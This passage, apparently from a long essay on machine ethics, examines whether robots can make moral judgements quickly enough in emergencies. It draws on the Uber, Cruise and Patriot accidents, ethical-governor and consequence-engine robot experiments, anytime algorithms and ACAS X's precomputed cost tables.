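Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. According to the log, it then needed another 0.1 to 0.3 seconds with a stable label before it predicted any movement. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped, because the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing this way.

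At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the "other" object. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and an emergency rule took effect. The rule applied whenever the car would have to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increase its braking very abruptly, to prevent a collision. It suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took control. The car did not alert the operator when that second began.

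After that second, the rule allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if this would prevent the collision completely, which it no longer could. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

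A rough calculation shows the effect of the one-second delay. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before it hit her. If it had started to brake then, reaching 7 metres per second squared after 0.2 seconds of pressure build-up, it would have hit her at about 24 mph, and she would have had slightly longer to get out of the way. Uber's designers would also have had to relax the software's limit on how fast the braking force could rise.

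The rule failed because it first had a false input and was then wrong for the case, not because it was computed too late. For 4.4 seconds, the software did not place the woman in the car's path. It then predicted her position correctly, and although it still wrongly labelled her a "bicycle", a rule of "brake for anything here" would have worked. The emergency rule instead delayed braking and then prevented hard braking if that would only make the collision less severe.

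The software used the lost second to verify the hazard, so someone defending the objection could call it thinking time, but designers had fixed its length. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Such manoeuvres can also hurt people. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the preceding year and a half, though the NTSB does not say that false alarms caused any of those crashes.

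Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. It also made the software keep an object's history when the label changed, and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation, the revised software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the car braked in time. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In another simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations.

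The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Uber relied on her to intervene when its software did not brake, but did not ensure that she was watching the road.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

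Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and filed a redacted version with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with a law firm's report into a single timeline. The times here count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
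| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.55 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.41 | The software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
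| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid hitting her, which was also when she landed in its lane. If the software had started responding only then, it would have had no time for recognition or judgement. It took 370 milliseconds to predict the collision and another 160 to send the commands.

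The robotaxi had earlier warnings. Its software checked whether the Nissan or the woman would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not slow the car in response. Exponent concluded that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, which put the last moment to brake more than two seconds after the Nissan hit the woman. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had enough time, although a human driver probably would not have. Exponent puts a typical driver's reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds.

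Koopman also found that the robotaxi had earlier sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to reduce speed when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had already identified her as a pedestrian, so a hard-coded version of this rule would have taken almost no time to apply, and the car would have approached the accident more slowly.

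How to treat an unknown object is also a value judgement. The software failed to recognise the tumbling woman consistently, but a default helped, because it detected "occupied space" ahead and braked in case it was a person. Uber's software in 2018 had effectively done the opposite, ignoring an "other" object unless it was directly in the way.

After the impact, a rule determined whether the car would stop at once or pull over to the edge of the road, based partly on how severe the collision seemed and where the object had hit the car. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact, so the software inferred that she had been beside the car and chose to pull over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of that lane, so it moved off to look for a place to stop. If the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed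 where it was, even though the software had misread the impact.

A false input set off the pull-over rule, and the computation was, if anything, too fast. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their permission, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. He also argues that the rule was wrong for this case, because it should have kept the car's behaviour safe even when the software mistook the type of impact, and a map error was likely to occur eventually.

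Pulling over was also meant to be a fallback action. The industry calls its goal a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this only means a stable stop, not necessarily one with minimal risk. A fallback can do harm too if the robot has misjudged its situation.

A simpler rule ended the dragging early, when the robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The rule compared the rotation of the wheels and stopped the car when the mismatch became too large, but the software never recognised that someone was underneath. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still after this collision.

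### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US air defence system that classifies objects on radar and lets its crew fire missiles at them. On 22 March 2003 (23 March local time), a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of the aircraft's crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

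The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming towards them. The computer had classified the Tornado as one because of its flight profile as it began its descent and because it did not reply to the battery's friend-or-foe signal. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their self-defence rules, which permitted it.

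According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The two figures are compatible because the shorter one covers only the decision to fire.

Both inputs to the classification were misleading. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The aircraft could also have identified itself with a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for that mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

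Here too the rule ran in time, but its input was false and it was too permissive for such an unreliable classification. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

Uber and the Patriot battery erred in opposite directions. Uber delayed action to avoid false alarms, and its car hit a person. The Patriot crew fired early because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them, but the aircraft they shot down was a friendly Tornado. Before anyone saw it, their firing doctrine had put protecting the battery ahead of waiting to be sure.

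About ten days later, in April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. Extra people are a weak check if they share the same mistaken picture. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) mentions a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

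Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies over Iraq, so almost any aircraft there was American or British. When real threats are this rare, even a fairly accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. Coyle concluded that if the Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

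### How far three accidents can settle the question

These cases show that rules can fail in an emergency even when the machine has time to compute them. Uber's software had 5.6 seconds and the Patriot crew had about a minute. In both cases a fixed rule worked as its designers intended, but the description of the world it relied on was wrong or had been wrong for too long. Cruise's pull-over is an even clearer example, since a slower response might have spared the woman from being dragged.

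Three cases cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs. They stand out because they were notorious and investigators published detailed accounts of them. When a rule works in time, there is usually no accident to investigate. The accounts are also limited as evidence, because Exponent relied on data from the company that was paying it, and the public version of its analysis omits much of the technical detail.

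Each accident also had several causes, so the labels "false input" and "wrong rule" simplify what happened. When the British government released the summary of the Tornado inquiry, the minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004). In Tempe, too, better tracking, immediate braking or an attentive operator might each have saved the woman's life.

The most important limit of this evidence is that it doesn't test premise 3 of the objection, that judging takes longer than the time that remains. Neither car tried to weigh one person's safety against another's, and the Patriot crew applied a standing rule, so these accidents can't show how long such a judgement would take, or that a robot could make it in time.

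A crash log would support the objection only if it showed that the software recognised the situation correctly and early, then missed the deadline while evaluating a rule. The closest match in these cases is the 160 milliseconds between the Cruise robotaxi's prediction of a collision and its braking command. The public timeline does not break that interval down, but even if rule evaluation took all of it, eliminating the delay would have lowered the impact speed by at most about 3 mph.

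## Robots that work out consequences while they act

Those accidents did not test run-time judgement, but a few research robots have attempted something close to it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 machine ethics systems, few of which were physical robots. When Vanderelst and Winfield wrote *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), they knew of only two earlier projects that had given a physical robot any moral principles, one of them Winfield's own.

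A robot that judges at run time has to repeat a cycle. It lists the actions open to it, predicts the results of each, scores those results and picks an action, then starts again because its surroundings have changed. Whether it can keep up depends on the length of the cycle, the number of actions it considers and how far ahead it predicts.

### Checking what another program proposes

The simplest arrangement leaves the choice of action to an ordinary control program and adds a checker that can veto it. Researchers generally credit the first working example to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, as Dennis and Fisher note. In 2009 the group described an *ethical governor* for armed drones, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within its speed limits. It works in four steps:

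1. It turns sensor and mission data into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these with a stored list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single match means a veto.
3. It looks for a rule that requires an attack, and vetoes the attack if there is none.
4. It searches through weapons and release positions for the combination that does least damage to bystanders and buildings. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it vetoes the attack.

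In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

The fourth step weighs lives partly at run time. The program estimates casualties for each position as it runs, but the designers decided beforehand how much harm is acceptable, in a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of collateral damage. They marked each of its 20 cells "permissible" or "forbidden" (with invented values, for the demonstration), so the governor only has to look up the answer.

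It also has a fallback action, which is to carry on without firing. A governor that ran late would therefore hold fire, which is usually the safer mistake for bystanders but not for anyone the shot would have protected.

The case studies compromised on recognition. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the targets' identities, whereas the Patriot crew did not have a correct identification in 2003.

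*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that checks whole plans. ETHAN compares plans only in exceptional circumstances, on the assumption that engineers have already tested the aircraft's normal behaviour. A separate planning program then proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people", "do not collide with aircraft" or one of the Rules of the Air. ETHAN looks up how serious those violations are in the current context and picks the least bad plan. If its policy ranks injuring people as worse than breaking an air traffic rule, it will land on a forbidden runway rather than in a crowded field.

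Because this last step is so small, Dennis and colleagues could apply *model checking* to it, in which one program explores every state another can reach. They showed that the agent violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse, given the information it has. The proof covers only the choice between labelled plans, so the planner could still take too long or label a plan wrongly.

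Dennis and Fisher recommend separating the assessment of a situation from the application of the rules. In their design, specialised modules assess the situation in real time, one for each ethical feature such as safety or privacy, and a central "arbiter" applies the rules to their reports. Engineers could then time recognition and prediction separately from the application of the rules.

### Thirty possible futures every half second

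Other researchers wanted the robot to do the predicting too. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built what they call a *consequence engine*, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings in which the robot tries out each possible action before performing one. They explain it with a person walking towards a hole. The robot has four options, and the engine rates the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

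| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

The rule is that the robot chooses the action safest for the human, or the one safest for itself if the human is equally safe whatever it does. Here it bumps into the human, much as Robbie winded Gloria. Unlike the strict formal version of Asimov's First Law, this rule compares harms instead of forbidding them all, so it can't rule out every option. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, grants that an ethicist might not call such a robot ethical in any formal sense, but thinks even a minimally ethical robot could be useful.

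The team experimented with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and another without it stood in for the human. The "hole" was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on each side, which the stand-in could not detect.

The engine started afresh every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could get through 300 simulated seconds per cycle. Looking 10 seconds ahead, that was enough for 30 actions. The budget follows a simple equation:

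number of actions × look-ahead = simulator speed × cycle time

30 × 10 s = 600 × 0.5 s

Looking 20 seconds ahead would have left the robot time to simulate only 15 actions. If it had considered changing course once along the way, with 30 choices each time, it would have had to simulate 900 combinations, and each cycle would have taken 15 seconds. Modelling more people would also slow the simulator. These limits are an example of the trade-off Kanwal and colleagues describe between considering many beings and considering them thoroughly.

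To stay within the budget, the team gave the robot a grid of 6 by 5 points to which it could move, covering one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Simulating moves to every part of the arena would have taken too long. They made several other compromises:

- The simulator was too demanding for the robot's own computer, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi.
- An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the programmers entered the hole in advance, which spared the robot most of the recognition problem.
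- The engine assumed that the other robot would keep going in a straight line at the same speed.

Everything also moved slowly. The robot with the engine could cover at most one metre in ten seconds, or 5 centimetres per half-second cycle. A car at 50 km/h covers 6.9 metres in that time. In the earlier example with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car's 370 milliseconds would run out before the engine finished its first cycle.

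Within these limits, the engine worked. On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When its companion headed for the hole, the robot drove into its path each time, and the companion's collision avoidance made the companion turn aside.

### Five options instead of thirty

Vanderelst and Winfield later put a similar engine on small humanoid NAO robots. It completed about one cycle a second and compared at most five options. Two were fixed places in the arena, and the other three were points along the other robot's predicted path where the NAO might intercept it. The program left out any point that the NAO could not reach before the other robot.

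| | E-puck engine | NAO engine |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.5 s | about 1 s |
| Options per cycle | about 30 | at most 5 |
| Look-ahead | 10 s | to the predicted end of each path |
| Top speed of the robot with the engine | 10 cm/s | 8 cm/s |
| Speed of the human's stand-in | 7 cm/s | 3 cm/s |

They kept the list short because fewer options make the robot more responsive and because a study of human reasoning suggests that people compare only two or three strategies at a time.

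To score an option, the engine converts the human's predicted distance from the danger into a safety value between 0 and 1. If that value is 0.75 or less, which means a distance of about 36 centimetres or less, only that value counts towards the score. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys an order.

Four experiments tested whether a robot that worked out consequences while it acted would follow the ranking of Asimov's laws. The robot avoided a dangerous place unless it was ordered to go there. It approached that place to stop a second robot from reaching the danger. When it had orders to go elsewhere, it disobeyed them until the second robot was safe, then carried them out.

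A short list of options saves time, but part of the judgement is then made in choosing what goes on the list. Dennis and Fisher observe that the control program that suggested the five options was already implicitly using ethical considerations, because it selected interception points as worth suggesting. If the best action is missing from the list, the robot cannot choose it, however carefully it scores the others. Here, for instance, a robot that could shout a warning would never evaluate that action, because it is not one of the five options.

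Formally proving what an engine will do requires an even simpler world. For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the engine's numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. Their test world was a grid of 25 squares with one hole in the middle.

### When two need rescuing

Winfield and colleagues also gave the e-puck robot a dilemma, in which two stand-ins for humans headed towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot rescued both of them 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times.

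In the team's snapshots of one failed run, the robot detected at 5.7 seconds that both were in danger. At 7.6 seconds it was still undecided, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either. It then turned round and drove to its own goal.

Those 4.8 seconds were long enough for nine complete cycles, and the engine simulated its 30 actions every half second as designed. The robot failed because the judgement came out as a tie and because it repeated the judgement each cycle with no memory of the last one, not because the judgement took too long.

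Starting afresh normally helps, because the simulation is never quite accurate and each restart from the true positions corrects the accumulated error. But in a tie, it also discards the fact that the robot has already driven some way towards one of the two, so a tiny measurement error can favour the left one in one cycle and the right one in the next. The scoring probably made this worse, because it attracts the robot towards anyone in danger, and equal attractions from either side combine to pull it towards the space in between.

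Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful runs to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same positions or times, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other. When it did, the robot set off towards the first danger, which broke the tie.

A *commitment rule* would have the robot keep its chosen target until the target is safe, out of reach or clearly less urgent than another. In a simplified example, a robot is midway between two people, 30 centimetres from each, and has ten cycles in which to act, moving 5 centimetres per cycle. If it commits to one person, it arrives after six cycles. If it picks a direction at random in every cycle, it reaches somebody in time in only 13% of cases. The robot cannot save both people in either case, because they are 60 centimetres apart and at most four cycles remain after it reaches the first.

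A robot can also be too committed to its choice. If it never reconsiders, it will keep chasing someone who has already turned away from the hole. A common compromise is to switch only when another option is better by some margin. The NAO engine similarly enforces the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that small errors don't make the robot change direction. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this with a single person in danger. With two in equal danger, neither rescue would lead by 0.2, and the robot might carry on with what it was doing before.

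The e-puck team could easily have added a rule for ties, but chose not to because it "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". That is reasonable for real robots, though without a rule the robot saved nobody in 14 runs. It may be hard to decide whom to save, but saving one person is clearly better than saving neither, and even a coin toss would probably have achieved that more often, provided that the robot stuck to the result. A toss takes microseconds and treats both people equally.

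Programmers can also settle a tie without noticing. *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), a student project at the University of Bergen, describes a simulated robot that keeps people out of lava on a grid. The robot considers the people one by one and rescues the one in the greatest danger. If two are in equal danger, it saves the last one it considered. In a typical loop of this kind, the program compares each new score with the highest so far. Changing the test from "greater than" (>) to "greater than or equal to" (>=) adds one character to the code and makes the robot rescue the last of two equals instead of the first.

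The simulated robot rates danger as only "low" or "high", depending on the distance to the lava. Small differences don't change the rating, so the robot's choice is less likely to flip back and forth. But such coarse ratings also cause false alarms. In one test, the robot tried to stop a person whose path ran close to the lava without ever crossing it. The simulation provides little evidence about speed, because the people and the robot take turns and the robot has as long as it needs to decide.

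The two algorithms that Stenseke and Balkenius compared differ in much the same way. One compared all the recorded values every time, which resembles the consequence engine, except that the algorithm remembered the values. The other saved the winner as a rule, which adds a form of commitment because the answer stays the same the next time. Both settled on their best results after about 100 decisions. Their step counts show relative effort, but don't establish whether either algorithm would meet a deadline in milliseconds.

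The robot experiments are also about a decade old, and a faster computer would help. With a simulator ten times as fast, the e-puck engine could test 300 actions every half second, or the same 30 actions every 50 milliseconds. The shorter cycle would be well within the car's deadline if a street were as simple to simulate as an empty arena. But the robot would still waver between two people in equal danger, and it would switch between them more often.

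### Having an answer ready at any time

Another weakness in an emergency is that the consequence engine passes on its scores only after it has tested all 30 actions. If someone interrupted it after 0.4 seconds, they would get no scores from that cycle, even though it had already simulated 24 of the actions.

An *anytime algorithm* avoids this. It produces a usable answer almost immediately and keeps improving it, so the robot can use the best answer so far whenever it needs one. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the late 1980s, in work on planning under time pressure. Shlomo Zilberstein and others later developed the theory of when such a program should stop. The consequence engine would need only a small change. It takes about 17 milliseconds to simulate each action, so it could start with the most promising ones and keep the best result available throughout.

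To decide when the robot should stop computing, the designers need a *performance profile*, which shows how good the answer typically is after a given time. The robot should continue as long as the next improvement is worth the delay.

The car from the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h and has 8 metres left to brake before it reaches a pedestrian. If it brakes fully at once, it hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. Suppose it can instead look for a better manoeuvre, such as moving towards the edge of the lane for a longer braking distance, but doesn't brake while it looks. The braking formula gives the effect of this delay on the impact speed. The figures for the improvements are invented, but the improvements get smaller as the search goes on, as they usually do.

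| Time spent planning | Impact speed from delay alone | Improvement from a better manoeuvre | Resulting impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 29.0 km/h | 0 | 29.0 km/h |
| 20 ms | 30.0 km/h | 3.0 km/h | 27.0 km/h |
| 50 ms | 31.4 km/h | 6.0 km/h | 25.4 km/h |
| 100 ms | 33.6 km/h | 9.0 km/h | 24.6 km/h |
| 150 ms | 35.7 km/h | 10.5 km/h | 25.2 km/h |
| 200 ms | 37.6 km/h | 11.0 km/h | 26.6 km/h |

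Of the times in the table, 100 milliseconds is the best. The next 50 milliseconds would improve the manoeuvre by 1.5 km/h but cost 2.1 km/h in delay. A car that planned for 200 milliseconds would have the best manoeuvre and a worse collision. (If it can start braking while it plans, the delay costs much less, and it can afford to plan for longer.)

Some programs need to know their time limit before they start. Zilberstein calls these *contract algorithms*, and the e-puck engine is close to one, since the team chose the number of actions to fill exactly half a second. A programmer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling the limit each time, say 10, 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds. In the worst case, the interruption comes just before a run finishes, and the last complete run has had about a quarter of the total time.

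Anytime algorithms answer much of the objection about speed, because a robot that uses one always has an action ready when the deadline arrives. They suit some moral rules better than others, though. A robot looking for the lowest impact speed can usually find a decent answer halfway through the search. But to check whether a plan could have avoided a harm, it may have to test every subset of the plan's steps, and the last subset can change the result. If the robot stops early, it can report only that it has found no violation so far.

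The method also requires a definition of "better". The table uses only one measure, the speed at which the car hits one pedestrian. If a manoeuvre lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises it for a cyclist, the car needs a way to weigh one risk against the other before it can calculate whether its answer is improving.

In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a planner for self-driving cars that uses such an exchange rate. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

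As road users are added, the work for a planner of this type grows much more slowly than for one that considers every joint future. If it scores 200 paths against ten road users at 50 moments each, it makes 100,000 evaluations, which take 33 milliseconds on a 3 GHz processor at 1,000 cycles each. An eleventh road user adds 10% to that time, whereas it tripled the time in the earlier example of joint futures. As before, scoring road users separately can miss interactions between them. The car calculates the risks as it drives, but its designers choose the weights of the five principles in advance.

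### Keeping people's options open

All these systems need someone to spell out which outcomes are harmful. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani of the University of Hertfordshire have proposed replacing written laws with a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent can affect its own future. A robot would try to maintain or increase its own empowerment and that of the people around it. According to *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, an essay by the Hertfordshire group in Scientific American, opening a locked door increases a person's empowerment, restraining the person reduces it for a while, and a serious injury can remove it altogether. The robot would normally avoid pushing people, but would push someone out of the way of a falling object.

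The formal definition comes from information theory. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its next n actions can carry about the state it ends up in. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps.

A person on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions at each step. With two steps, the person can reach 13 squares in the open, so their empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. In the corner of a room, they can reach only 6 squares, which gives 2.6 bits. A person locked in a cell of one square has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot could work out from this that unlocking the cell is a good idea, without any rule about doors.

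The value still has to be computed, and the work grows quickly with the length of the sequence. With five choices for each move, there are 25 sequences of two moves but nearly 9.8 million sequences of ten. A robot with 30 possible actions and two people to consider would need 60 such values per decision. Computing all 60 by trying every sequence of ten moves, at 1,000 cycles per sequence, would take a 3 GHz processor more than three minutes.

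On a predictable grid, the program can save work by counting the 221 squares within reach instead of the routes to them. Real actions have uncertain effects, so the program has to search for the mix of actions that carries the most information. According to the essay in Scientific American, the group still has much work to do on "scaling up its efficiency".

Empowerment may work better than a fixed list of rules in situations nobody foresaw, but it replaces a rule that needs interpretation with a quantity that needs a lot of computation. Designers would also still have to make value judgements. A lie or a moment of severe pain may leave a person's options almost unchanged, so they would have to accept that such harms hardly count or add a separate rule for them. They would also have to decide how to compare one person's loss of options with another's. If two people were heading for the same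 hole from equal distances, both would stand to lose the same amount, and the robot would need a rule for breaking the tie.

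## Making the judgement before the robot acts

The e-puck team gave its robot no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger. If the team had written one, the robot could have applied it in microseconds. The main reply to the objection about speed is that any hard-coded rule stores a judgement people made when they had time to think. At run time the robot only has to recognise the situation and look up the answer, which in theory takes a constant number of steps.

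The philosopher Patrick Lin makes this point about self-driving cars, mainly as a warning to their makers. If a driver startled by a deer swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family, prosecutors probably won't treat it as a crime, because the driver had no time to think. Programmers don't have that excuse, because they decide what the car will do a year or more in advance, under no real time pressure. Lin therefore expects better decisions from them.

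In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) imagines a lawsuit in 2034 over a driverless car that killed a drunk man who had fallen in front of it. The car had no time to stop, but it could have crossed a double yellow line and hit an empty vehicle instead, and the family's lawyer asks the software designer why it didn't. Goodall points out that a car's confidence that crossing the line is safe will rarely be 100%. It might be 98% or 99.99%, so engineers have to decide ahead of time how much confidence is enough, and whether a fallen pedestrian justifies a lower threshold than a plastic bag.

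The confidence threshold for swerving depends on a ratio of harms, as it does for emergency braking. If a head-on crash is three times as bad as hitting the pedestrian, the car should swerve once it is 67% confident that the other lane is clear. If the crash is 10,000 times as bad as driving over a plastic bag, the car should be 99.99% confident before it swerves to avoid the bag.

### Situations nobody thought of

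The obvious criticism is that designers cannot foresee every case. Goodall accepts this, and expects cars to face "situations that programmers often will not have considered". In Lin's example, a car is waiting while children cross in front of it, and a truck is about to hit it from behind. The designers have written a sensible rule that the car should move into a free space if another vehicle is about to hit it. The car turns right, and the truck hits the children instead.

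A robot that worked out the consequences at run time might detect the children, if it had enough time. The stored rule is fast because it does not take them into account. Designers who judge in advance avoid the delay, but they risk failing condition (b), meaning that the stored action is wrong for some instance of the situation.

That risk remains even when the designers mean well. Goodall imagines a car that uses past legal settlements to estimate how much harm a crash does in each district, then adjusts how much room it gives pedestrians there. If people in poor districts settled for less money, the car would drive closer to them. Every car with the software would do this, even though nobody had chosen it.

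Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 that the dilemmas in this debate are the wrong test and should not guide engineering or policy. They reasoned that a car on a real road would very rarely have to choose between killing one person and killing another, could hardly ever tell with confidence that it faced such a choice, and would probably lack the control to carry out its decision precisely. In a later paper, they proposed testing whether cars show common sense in more ordinary traffic, much as examiners test human drivers.

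If they are right, premise 2 of the objection seldom holds for cars, because few emergencies require ranking one person above another within a fraction of a second. But value judgements also arise in ordinary driving. Goodall describes a Google patent in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves slightly away from the truck. This lowers the total risk but shifts some of it onto the people in the small car. It would hardly matter if one driver did this, but it could if every driverless car followed the same rule. The car has plenty of time to choose its position, so the difficulty is fairness rather than computing speed.

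Goodall defends far-fetched dilemmas as stress tests for software. Suppose designers rank pedestrians above everyone else, and a pedestrian steps out in a two-lane tunnel. A car that cannot stop would swerve into an oncoming bus full of passengers. Even if this rarely happens, the example is useful because it exposes a flaw in the ranking while the designers can still correct it. This use is compatible with most of what De Freitas and colleagues say, since a dilemma can help find mistakes at design time even if it is a poor measure of how a car drives.

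### How ACAS X turns costs into advice

Aircraft collision avoidance is probably the best documented example of judging in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two main systems. The older one, TCAS, is compulsory on large airliners and consists of hand-written if-then rules. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines, and if the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it advises the pilots to climb, descend or level off. In simulations, it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and the pilots comply. Hard-coded rules can therefore be fast enough for at least this kind of emergency.

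TCAS also shows that engineers cannot foresee every situation when they write rules. In 2002, two airliners approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction and descended. TCAS then needed to tell the other crew to climb, but its rules did not allow that reversal, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later modified the rules to handle this situation. Such changes are slow because any new rule can interact with many old ones. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision of TCAS took nearly six years, although it contained only a few changes.

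Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table of numbers. Engineers produce and use the table in four steps:

1. They write a model of how an encounter may develop. It includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and the chance that pilots respond late.
2. They assign costs to bad outcomes: a large one for a near collision, and small ones for alerting the pilots or for strengthening or reversing the advice.
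3. A program calculates the expected cost of every available action in every situation in the model and stores the results.
4. In flight, the system estimates its situation once a second, looks up the costs and advises the action with the lowest.

Step 3 uses *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment when the aircraft meet and works backwards. A toy example shows how. Suppose that the height difference between two aircraft comes in steps, and that they collide if it is zero when they meet. In each second the difference falls by one step, stays the same or rises by one step, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Advice to climb shifts all three results up by a step, and advice to descend shifts them down. A collision costs 1, and each second of advice costs 0.01. (The online textbook example *Aircraft Collision Avoidance* uses the same three probabilities for random accelerations,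 and penalties of 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for a change of advice.)

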